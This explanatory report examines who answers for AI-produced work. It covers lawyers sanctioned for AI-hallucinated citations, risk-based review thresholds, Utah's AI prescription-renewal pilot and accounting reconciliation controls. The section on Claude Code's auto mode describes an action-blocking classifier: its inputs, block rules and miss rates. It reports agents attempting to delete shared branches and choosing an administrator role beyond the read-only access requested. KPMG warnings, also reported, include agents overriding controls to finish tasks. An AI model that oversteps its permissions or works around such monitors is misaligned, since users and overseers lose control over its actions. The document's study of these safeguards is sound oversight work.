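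- **United States v. Farris (Sixth Circuit, April).** A court-appointed defence lawyer drafted two briefs with a legal research tool, which Charlotin identifies as Westlaw's CoCounsel. Every case he cited was real, but three quotations were invented and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. He had left it to "staff" to supervise the tool's output. The court gave him credit for a prompt and candid response, but removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.
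- **Whiting v. City of Athens (Sixth Circuit, March).** Two lawyers filed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. They refused to answer the court's questions, including whether they had used AI. The court never established where the errors came from, but ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and awarded their opponents full legal fees for the appeal and double costs.
- **Lnu v. Blanche (Ninth Circuit, June).** Law graduates without licences wrote the arguments in a firm's immigration briefs, and the lawyers did not check their citations. One lawyer told the court three times that nobody had used AI, then said it was possible. The court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

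*Farris* is the most useful of the three for designing a check. Software that tested only whether each case existed would have passed both briefs, and a hurried lawyer doing the same test by hand might have passed them too.

The orders also show that a responsible person has work to do after an error gets through. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another 2026 appeal, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to alert the court and the other side at once and disclose where the error came from. Sullivan & Cromwell listed its mistakes and reviewed its other filings in the case. This is an advantage of having somebody answer for the work, because a gate does nothing more about a false citation after passing it.

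### The objection that signatures assign blame without finding errors

Every lawyer in these cases already had a duty to check. *Mata* was famous and bar associations issued warnings, yet the number of cases still rose from 14 to 207 in a year. A critic can fairly say that requiring a signature identifies whom to punish but doesn't make anyone read the cited judgments.

Some judges partly agree. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal court found that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and it disqualified three lawyers from the case. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Even lawyers who have been penalized may err again. A Colorado court sanctioned the lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* in 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations, and again in 2026 for wrongly describing a district court's decision as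 an appeals court's. Charlotin records that the court in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had confessed to misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training.

The largest penalties have grown, but the share of cases that led to a monetary sanction has fallen. The claim that cases rose while sanctions grew, which is often part of the objection, is therefore only partly right. The largest penalties went from $5,000 in *Mata* to $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which most of the money went on the other side's legal fees. Langham reports 97 monetary sanctions among 524 US cases in 2025 (18.5%) and 58 among 668 in 2026 up to late July (8.7%). Referrals for discipline fell from 59 to 21. The figures include people who represented themselves, and some of the 2026 cases will still lead to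 penalties, so the final drop may be smaller. Even so, the figures don't show that courts have tried consistent punishment and that it failed.

Fines alone may not persuade a busy lawyer to check citations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that checking 20 citations takes an hour, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. The median amount among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure is $3,000, according to Vaquill AI, so on money alone the check is worth doing only if skipping it carries more than a 10% chance of such a penalty. Suppose also that half of unchecked drafts contain a false citation and that courts catch half of those, both generous guesses. Only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries (27%) have a dollar figure above $1, so the chance of paying is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.27, or 7%. The rest of the incentive has to come from the threat of suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment.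 For many lawyers that is surely enough, but one who is short of time may think mainly about the hour.

### The objection that the signer becomes a crumple zone

Another objection is that the signer may take the blame for a system they could not realistically check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

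One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. They received much of the blame, but automation had left them with little practice at flying manually at high altitude, and they had to take over at a very bad moment.

How well this description fits professional work depends on whether the signer could have found the error. It fits *Mata* poorly, because Schwartz and LoDuca could have looked for the cases in a law library and had weeks to correct the record. It fits *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) better. In that case, a Mississippi federal court disqualified two local lawyers and fined them $1,000 each over filings that out-of-state colleagues had drafted, though the local lawyers could still have read the citations or declined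 to sign the filings. The description would fit much better if a company gave an accountant 1,000 reconciliations to approve in an afternoon, with no access to the bank statements, and later cited the approvals as proof of oversight.

Holding reviewers legally responsible is fair only if they have the source documents, enough time to check the output and the power to refuse approval. Rule 11 partly allows for this by requiring an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. The knowledge requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley protects executives in a similar way, but it also makes it easier for them to avoid blame by knowing little.

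### Replies to the objections

Defenders of the signature can reply that the use of AI has grown too. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 11% of lawyers used AI tools in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The number of recorded cases can be written as

*N* = *U* × *m* × *d*,

where *U* is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, *m* is the share of these that reach a court with a false authority in them, and *d* is the share of those that a court notices and writes about. Only *m* depends on how carefully lawyers check. From 2024 to 2025 *N* rose about fifteenfold. If *U* rose fivefold and *d* tripled, lawyers were exactly as careful as before.

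Nobody has measured *U* or *d*, so this is only a possibility. The share of lawyers who use AI could not have risen fivefold from 30%, so each of them would also have had to use it for more filings. A large rise in *d* is plausible, since judges and opponents now know what to look for. The increase has slowed, too. The database shows about 0.6 US lawyer cases a day in 2025 and 1.3 a day in 2026, and growing use could explain a doubling much more easily than a fifteenfold rise. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the duty has failed, and they can't show that it works either. A count of the errors lawyers caught before filing would be far more informative, but courts never see those errors.

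A second reply is that most of these failures happened because people did not check, so they are little evidence of what happens when people do. In the 19 matters on Vaquill AI's list, a lawyer usually took text from an AI tool and nobody compared it with the judgments before filing. This reply is persuasive for invented cases but weaker for subtler errors, because a lawyer who reads a judgment and misunderstands it rarely appears in a database of AI hallucinations. Sullivan & Cromwell's review also failed to detect the errors, possibly because the reviewers never opened the sources. Experiments, unlike court records, can measure how many errors careful reviewers miss.

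Defenders can also point out that the duty leaves room for better tools. A lawyer may use an automated citation checker to find missing cases and altered quotations, and spend the time saved reading what the real cases decided. *Noland* does not rule this out. The lawyer there went wrong by using AI platforms instead of reading the cases himself, and by not reading even the finished brief. Florida's rule gives lawyers a reason to buy such tools, because a lawyer must answer for a false citation even after trying to be careful.

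The reply about tools works best when there are few enough outputs for one person to read. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each of 30 authorities can read the relevant parts in five hours, which is reasonable for an important brief. An accountant who spent three minutes on each of a month's 20,000 ledger entries would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. No penalty can make that possible. The accountant can still sign for the ledger, as finance chiefs do, but somebody or something else has to decide which entries a person reads.

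## The view that an automatic gate should decide what a person reviews

An accountant who has 50 hours a month for checking and spends three minutes on each entry can review 1,000 of a ledger's 20,000 entries. If she picks them at random, she will see about 5% of the errors. Supporters of automatic gating would have software choose the entries, passing those that look routine and sending her the doubtful ones. If the 1,000 entries she receives contain 80% of the errors, she will see sixteen times as many errors in the same time.

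Supporters also argue that people who have to approve everything stop checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the individual actions it asked about. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people examine a proposal when it seems worth the effort.

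About 62% of users had gone further and either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer's operating system. A firm that requires approval for every action may therefore get less real review than one that asks rarely. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its figures on what users do are still useful evidence.

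### Setting the threshold

A gate of this kind passes cases whose reliability score reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Raising the threshold gives the reviewer more work but lets fewer errors through. A firm can also choose the threshold based on how much its staff have time to review. If they can review 20% of the output, the firm sets the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 20% fall below it.

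In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that remain after different amounts of review. They used 720 answers based on financial reports and scientific claims, and deliberately made half of them wrong. The last column shows the results when a reviewer starts with the answers software rates most likely to be wrong.

| Share reviewed | Answers reviewed | Wrong answers left unread, random order | Wrong answers left unread, riskiest first |
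|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 72 | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 144 | 80% | 60.5% |
| 40% | 288 | 60% | 27.4% |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unread. The software came very close to this limit, so only more review time could have reduced that share much further.

Errors are usually rarer in real work. When Park and colleagues made only 5% of the answers wrong, reviewing the riskiest 20% left 15.5% of the wrong ones unread. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 200 reviews would find about 42 of the 50 errors and leave about 8 among the other 800. Picking at random from those 800, a reviewer would have to read about 100 answers to find one more error. It may be sensible to stop there if the answers are product descriptions, but if they are prescriptions, eight patients could get the wrong drug.

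The same tradeoff appears with actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate with two steps. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second step, which reconsiders whatever the filter stops, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, the same kind of effect as lowering the threshold.

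### When the riskiest case is not the best use of a reviewer

Ranking cases by risk assumes that a reviewer helps equally with every error. Park and colleagues argue that some errors are much easier to put right than others, and they rank answers by a different quantity:

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily someone could correct it from the available evidence, *h* is how much harm it would do, and *q* is the cost of reviewing it.

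Suppose one answer probably exaggerates the scope of a scientific finding (*r* = 0.9), and another may contain a number miscopied from a table (*r* = 0.5). Park and colleagues give errors of scope a *c* of 0.09, because the source may show that a claim is too broad without showing exactly how to narrow it. They give wrong numbers a *c* of 1, because the right number is in the table. They also rate errors of scope as twice as harmful as wrong numbers. If both reviews take the same effort, the value of reviewing the exaggerated finding is 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 ≈ 0.16, and the value of reviewing the number is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The reviewer should therefore start with the number, although it is less likely to be wrong.

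In the main test, with 20% of the answers reviewed, the two rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by risk found only about 43 that a fixed rule could correct from the evidence, while ranking by review value found about 102.

Ranking by review value has a drawback that matters in regulated work. When Park and colleagues weighted wrong answers by harm, the answers left unread accounted for 67% of the harm under ranking by review value, compared with 55% under ranking by risk. In the breakdown by error type, ranking by review value also left every error of scope unread. Citing a real case for more than the court decided, as the briefs in *Farris* did, is an error of this kind.

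The test also gives a reviewer no credit for rejecting a wrong answer without correcting it. A lawyer or pharmacist can refuse to release something doubtful, which protects the court or the patient even if nobody yet knows the right answer. For them, ease of correction should count for less and harm for more. Park and colleagues set the values of *c* and *h* by hand, used artificial errors, and found that a large enough change in the values removed the advantage. The formula is still a useful reminder that a firm has to decide what its reviewers are for before it can rank their work.

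### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the two-step gate described above, is an example of an action gate in a widely sold product. Most of what the agent does never reaches the classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action. File reads and searches pass automatically, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a program that tidies code. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review them later with version control, software that records each change. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode suspends any user rule so broad that it would let the agent run any code.

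The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and also removes the contents of any files and web pages the agent has read. The classifier then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging;
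- using code, passwords or services that the agent has no reason to trust;
- skipping review or changing systems that other people share.

By default, auto mode treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. It allows some actions that would otherwise break a rule, but only if the user clearly requests them. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, auto mode caught an agent choosing a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

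When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if there is no one to ask. The user therefore sees far fewer cases than in an office where every doubtful item goes to a person. False alarms cause little disruption, since the agent usually only has to try again.

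Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. It remained optional for large companies at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. Anthropic defends the change partly by citing an experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and paid testers blocked 13.6%. But for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on, Anthropic says "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself."

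Auto mode checks whether an action is harmful or goes beyond what the user asked for, not whether a figure is right, so it would probably miss the swapped digits in the $41,500 journal entry. If the ledger is a spreadsheet in the project folder, the edit goes through without reaching the classifier. If the agent posts the entry through accounting software, the classifier receives the entry but not the invoice, because Anthropic leaves out everything the agent read. The classifier then has nothing to compare the figure with unless the user typed the correct amount.

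### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a similar arrangement on a question of content, namely whether a patient should keep taking a drug. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but has all three signatures.

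The state defends the pilot by arguing that escalation and delay can also harm patients. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and people who can't get one in time may stop taking their drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. It adds that doctors' offices often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It is therefore fairer to compare the pilot with this ordinary practice than with a careful examination that many patients never get.

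The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The office has since also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital.

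The memorandum also says that the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The exclusion is less strict than this suggests, because the memorandum proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and up-to-date laboratory results for those on blood thinners.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with the records of Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription. It must escalate the case to a physician if

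- Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose;
- pieces of information conflict;
- the case is more complex than set thresholds allow;
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.

The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. The agreement doesn't give the threshold values, so an outsider can't tell from the rules alone how cautious the system is.

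These rules can only respond to information the system has. Surescripts records show which drugs a patient has collected, but don't reliably include test results, new diagnoses or hospital notes. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the system may find no conflict and renew the prescription with full confidence. The memorandum accepts that such gaps matter most in the treatment of long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

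The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, rather than require, patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any refuse. A strict requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This is a reasonable compromise on access, but the gate will lack information it needs to escalate some of the most dangerous cases.

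### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physician review in three steps:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on whether physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in total or the first 250 in each class of drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that they would review the first 250 in each class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original rule set a single total of 250, and the state later amended it. Each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that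 group and with the office's approval.

The amended rule is much safer. Under the old one, 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The drug list has nine classes, so if the rule uses these as its groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before advance review can end for all of them. Even so, 250 good results in a class are too few to show that its error rate is close to zero.

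### The first five months

The published results come from the first phase, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Reports give the rate of agreement as either 91% or 97%, and both figures are correct. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other cases, that physician asked for more information and a second physician did a review. Overall, the first or second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

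For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and the first physician would hold back about 65 of them. About 22 would still lack approval after the second review. The 91% figure is the better guide to the later phases, because in those phases all 65 would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. The 97% figure includes renewals that a physician accepted only after getting more information.

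Whether a system passes could depend on which agreement figure is used. For its newer pilots, in which AI starts a treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. A system with Doctronic's results would fail by the first figure and pass by the second.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who checked the AI's work rather than deciding each case afresh. The state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic rated the risk in the AI's disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. It also said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The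 results so far cover an AI adviser whose work a physician reviews, so they can't show how the gate performs when it releases renewals on its own.

### Who answers for a renewal

To allow the pilot, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce rules on unlawful conduct, including the ban on practising without a licence, when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription under the agreement. It also waived some telehealth rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

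The waiver also protects Doctronic's clinicians. Every renewal names a physician as the prescriber, but the division will not discipline that physician for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely for being named and relying on the AI, provided they have no direct contact with the patient. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's statement in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". A physician named on an unread renewal faces much less risk of state discipline than a lawyer who signs a brief with unread citations, who risks suspension.

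A good argument for this arrangement is that it keeps the physician from taking the blame for a system that someone else built, while patients can still sue Doctronic. But then it matters whether Doctronic can pay. The signed agreement makes the company cover claims against the state, but has no clause requiring insurance. According to the FAQ, companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that Doctronic had bought such a policy, which holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

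Doctronic's terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, nearly every patient would have been limited to $200. In May 2026, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

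### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board also argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care. Its members said nobody had consulted them before the launch.

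The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. The department invited the board to look at the results and comment on future proposals, but pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

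The state's reply answers the demand for an immediate halt better than it answers the board's objection. The board was worried about an AI that acts without a physician, but the state described the first phase, when physicians are still involved. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, has asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence of safety before any AI renews prescriptions autonomously. That demand is more useful than suspension because the first phase can produce some of this evidence while physicians still check the AI's decisions before they affect patients.

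The state has since given the board a larger role. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators will review new proposals.

### The position in autumn 2026

Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026. In late October, the office's FAQ still stated that the agreement would not renew automatically and that the office would have to decide whether to continue it.

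Utah is expanding the programme. On 5 October, it announced three more pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. The state also signed agreements with two large health systems for future tests, KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports.

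The rules for Nolla are stricter than Doctronic's original terms. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first phase, and the system can't move past that phase if it has missed any of its hard stops, the conditions that must always block a case or send it to a person. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing everything. The hard stops exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, however confident the AI is. The office now requires such fixed rules in any future proposal to let AI start a prescription.

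## The view that fixed rules and separate records should do the checking

Many accountants would go further than Utah's hard stops and make fixed rules the main form of checking. In their view, where software can compute the right answer, or look it up in a record the agent can't change, neither a tired person nor a second language model should decide whether the work is correct. A program that compares two totals applies the same test at the end of the month as at the start. It can test all 20,000 entries in a ledger instead of a sample, and an auditor can rerun it a year later.

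ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, makes a similar case. Its *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem* describes most accounting as "calculator work" with clear rules, such as debits equalling credits, and says language models are better suited to judgement and ambiguity, as in long contracts. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* says a reviewer should not rely on an AI to confirm its own work. It quotes an expert who sometimes got a wrong answer when he asked an AI to check something in a financial model the AI had built.

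A rule is not enough by itself. The incorrect $41,500 journal entry balanced, so it would pass a rule that only checks whether debits equal credits. To catch that error, a company needs a second record of the payment from someone who did not rely on the agent.

### A small reconciliation

Double entry means that every transaction goes into at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. This exposes an entry with a missing side or unequal amounts, but not one that is wrong on both sides. Suppose that the $41,500 entry recorded a payment to the supplier, and that the bank actually sent the $14,500 on the invoice. The company's cash account and its bank statement for June might then look like this:

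| June | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Received from customer A | +$22,000 | +$22,000 |
| Paid to supplier | −$41,500 | −$14,500 |
| Rent | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Deposit from customer B, 30 June | +$3,800 | |
| Bank fee | | −$40 |
| Closing balance | $38,300 | $61,460 |

The closing balances differ by $23,160. A matching program pairs lines with the same amount and nearly the same date. It matches the lines for customer A and the rent, leaving four to explain. Customer B's deposit reached the bank on 1 July, so the July statement will confirm it. The fee is real, and the agent left it out of the ledger. The last two lines are the same payment, recorded with amounts that differ by $27,000. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so bookkeepers have long treated a difference divisible by nine as a sign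 of a swap.

With the payment and the fee corrected, the ledger shows $65,260. The bank balance plus the late deposit is also $65,260, so the reconciliation is complete.

A control total can find the same mistake earlier. Someone adds up the amounts on the source documents before the agent enters them, then compares that sum with the total of the agent's entries. If June's supplier invoices come to $86,200 and the agent's entries come to $113,200, the $27,000 difference appears the same day. The first total must come from the invoices, not the agent, or it will repeat the agent's error.

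Control totals miss errors that cancel out, and they miss correct amounts posted to the wrong supplier's account. Companies can guard against the second problem by also adding up the supplier numbers. This sum has no meaning of its own, but it usually changes if the agent picks the wrong supplier.

Neither the bank statement nor a control total shows what a payment was for. If the agent enters the correct $14,500 but files it under rent instead of equipment, every total still agrees. A rule can narrow the choice of account. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes how Digits, an accounting software company, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions. No general-purpose model classified more than 70% correctly. Blocking categories outside the client's own list of accounts reduced miscoding. Digits sells a system with this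 restriction. The restriction can't determine which of two listed accounts is correct.

### Separating the preparer from the approver

A reconciliation is only as trustworthy as the controls on who can change the records. Accountants therefore divide the work so that one person prepares a payment, another approves it, and a third reconciles the bank account. A false payment then gets through only if several people fail or conspire.

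Agents can undo this division without anyone intending it. The accounting firm KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (April 2026) that a workflow in which one agent directs several others can collapse separate roles into a single process. The risk is greater if the agents share a model, because one flaw can then affect all of them. Suppose a preparing agent and an approving agent both misread a blurred invoice as $41,500. The company then has two approvals on file but has effectively checked the amount once. The bank statement is a better check because the bank never read the invoice.

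*Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, Anthropic's example for its Cowork product, shows how easily the roles can merge. One agent reads bank exports and ledger files from a folder and matches the transactions. The user can ask it for a reconciliation report, correcting journal entries, or both. If it produces both, it is proposing corrections to the books based on its own matching. If it can also edit the folder, the company no longer has a separate bank record.

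A company can keep the convenience of using an agent and still separate the duties. It can copy the bank's data straight into a read-only folder, let the agent prepare the report and draft corrections, and have another person or a fixed program post the corrections. KPMG recommends giving agents the least access they need and making their actions traceable. It also asks whether each agent has its own user ID. If several agents share one account, an investigator may not be able to tell which one posted an entry.

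### What section 404 asks of a company that uses agents

For US listed companies, these arrangements are partly a legal matter. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to maintain adequate internal control over financial reporting and to assess in each annual report whether it is effective. Management's assessment supports the personal certifications that executives sign. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on whether the controls are effective.

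The law requires reasonable assurance, not perfection, but it covers possible errors as well as actual ones. A material weakness is a shortcoming in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get past them. Management can't call the controls effective if it finds even one. A company might therefore have a material weakness even if an agent posts a full year of correct entries, because nothing would have stopped a large error.

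KPMG's paper applies this way of thinking to agents. Apart from merged roles, it warns that

- staff may create agents that nobody has listed or taken responsibility for;
- an agent may override a control in order to finish its task;
- one agent may accept another's wrong output, because checking it is outside its task;
- an error may spread through connected systems and be hard to trace.

KPMG recommends having accountable people approve critical judgements, testing against results known to be right, and stopping an agent automatically when it behaves abnormally. It doesn't argue that fixed rules should do all the checking. One of its examples is an agent that performs a three-way match, in which a company compares a supplier's invoice with its purchase order and its record of the goods received. The agent is useful when the three documents come in different formats, but once it has extracted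 the quantities and prices, a fixed program will compare them more reliably.

Companies often get agents as a feature of accounting software they already use. They normally rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor describes and tests the software provider's controls that affect customers' accounts. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents, and that a vendor's AI certification generally doesn't cover the risks relevant to financial reporting. The customer's own staff may therefore have to do more of the checking, and the finance team may have to build a control for the new feature before switching it on.

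Fixed programs have an advantage when auditors test these controls. Under AS 2201, the US standard for such audits, an auditor can often rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed. This makes sense for a matching rule, which will treat the same two lines the same way next year, but much less sense for a language model, which may answer differently on a second reading and which the vendor may replace. KPMG therefore asks companies how they review and approve model updates.

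Most US companies assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* reports that COSO has called for additional controls over generative AI, covering transparency, validation and ethical safeguards. The article argues that automated reconciliations need both preventive and detective reviews. In the June example, a preventive control would compare the entry with the invoice and block the entry before it is posted. The bank reconciliation is a detective control, which finds the error afterwards.

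### Rules for machine-readable filings

Listed companies in the US file their accounts in XBRL, a format in which each number is tagged with what it measures, its period and its unit. Software can find total assets in any company's filing without interpreting the layout. It can also test relationships between the numbers, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, or whether a list of items adds up to its total. XBRL US, a non-profit standards body, publishes rules for such checks, including some that flag a negative value where only a positive one makes sense.

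Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how much such rules catch. The test used XBRL data from the annual reports of 43 large US companies and changed one number in each of 1,942 copies. A program with 15 rules raised no false alarms on the originals and caught 52.8% of the errors. The rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Share caught by the 15 rules |
|---|---|
| A figure differs between two statements | 100% |
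| Lines do not add up to their total | 31.0% |
| One figure changed by a set percentage | 32.0% |
| A figure conflicts with the previous year | 14.2% |

With almost no tolerance for differences, the program caught small errors about as often as large ones. Whether it caught an error depended on whether any rule covered the altered number. Allowing differences of up to 5% cut the share of errors caught to 21.5%.

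Adding rules didn't solve the problem, because with 30 rules the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. One added rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash that a company spent on investing, which isn't true of a company that also buys another business. The 15 rules avoided false alarms partly because Panda chose relationships that held exactly in the data and excluded companies whose figures didn't reconcile, so they would produce some false alarms on real filings.

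Panda also gave 105 of the statements to language models, with a checklist of relationships to test. Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported that this conflicted with current assets of $35.0 billion. The arithmetic was right, but the statement left out Cisco's other current assets. The checklist may have encouraged this mistake by listing simplified totals, so the result doesn't prove that these models would fail under other instructions.

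One model's result counts against excluding language models from checking altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in the sample and raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements, whereas the rules found 51.6% of the errors. Odd decimals in the altered figures helped the model, but it still found 79.0% of the errors when Panda rounded those figures like the other numbers. However, two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every correct statement when given the same checklist. A company that switched to a newer model could therefore make its checker useless even if it kept the same instructions.

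It seems sensible to run the rules first and then use a model to look for errors they don't cover, testing each new version of the model on correct statements before using it. A company checking its own accounts can also write more rules than an outsider, because its ledger contains the items that a summary leaves out.

### Letting the ledger do the adding

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fixed program can add to an agent's work. Its benchmark has 710 sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for invented businesses. For 480 sets, the model must write journal entries, cite a document for each, and report the final balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes. The other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, which the model should report instead of producing accounts.

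Tumpati and colleagues first compared each balance sheet the model reported with the correct one. They then fed the model's journal entries into a fixed ledger program and compared the balance sheet it calculated with the correct one.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet computed from its entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
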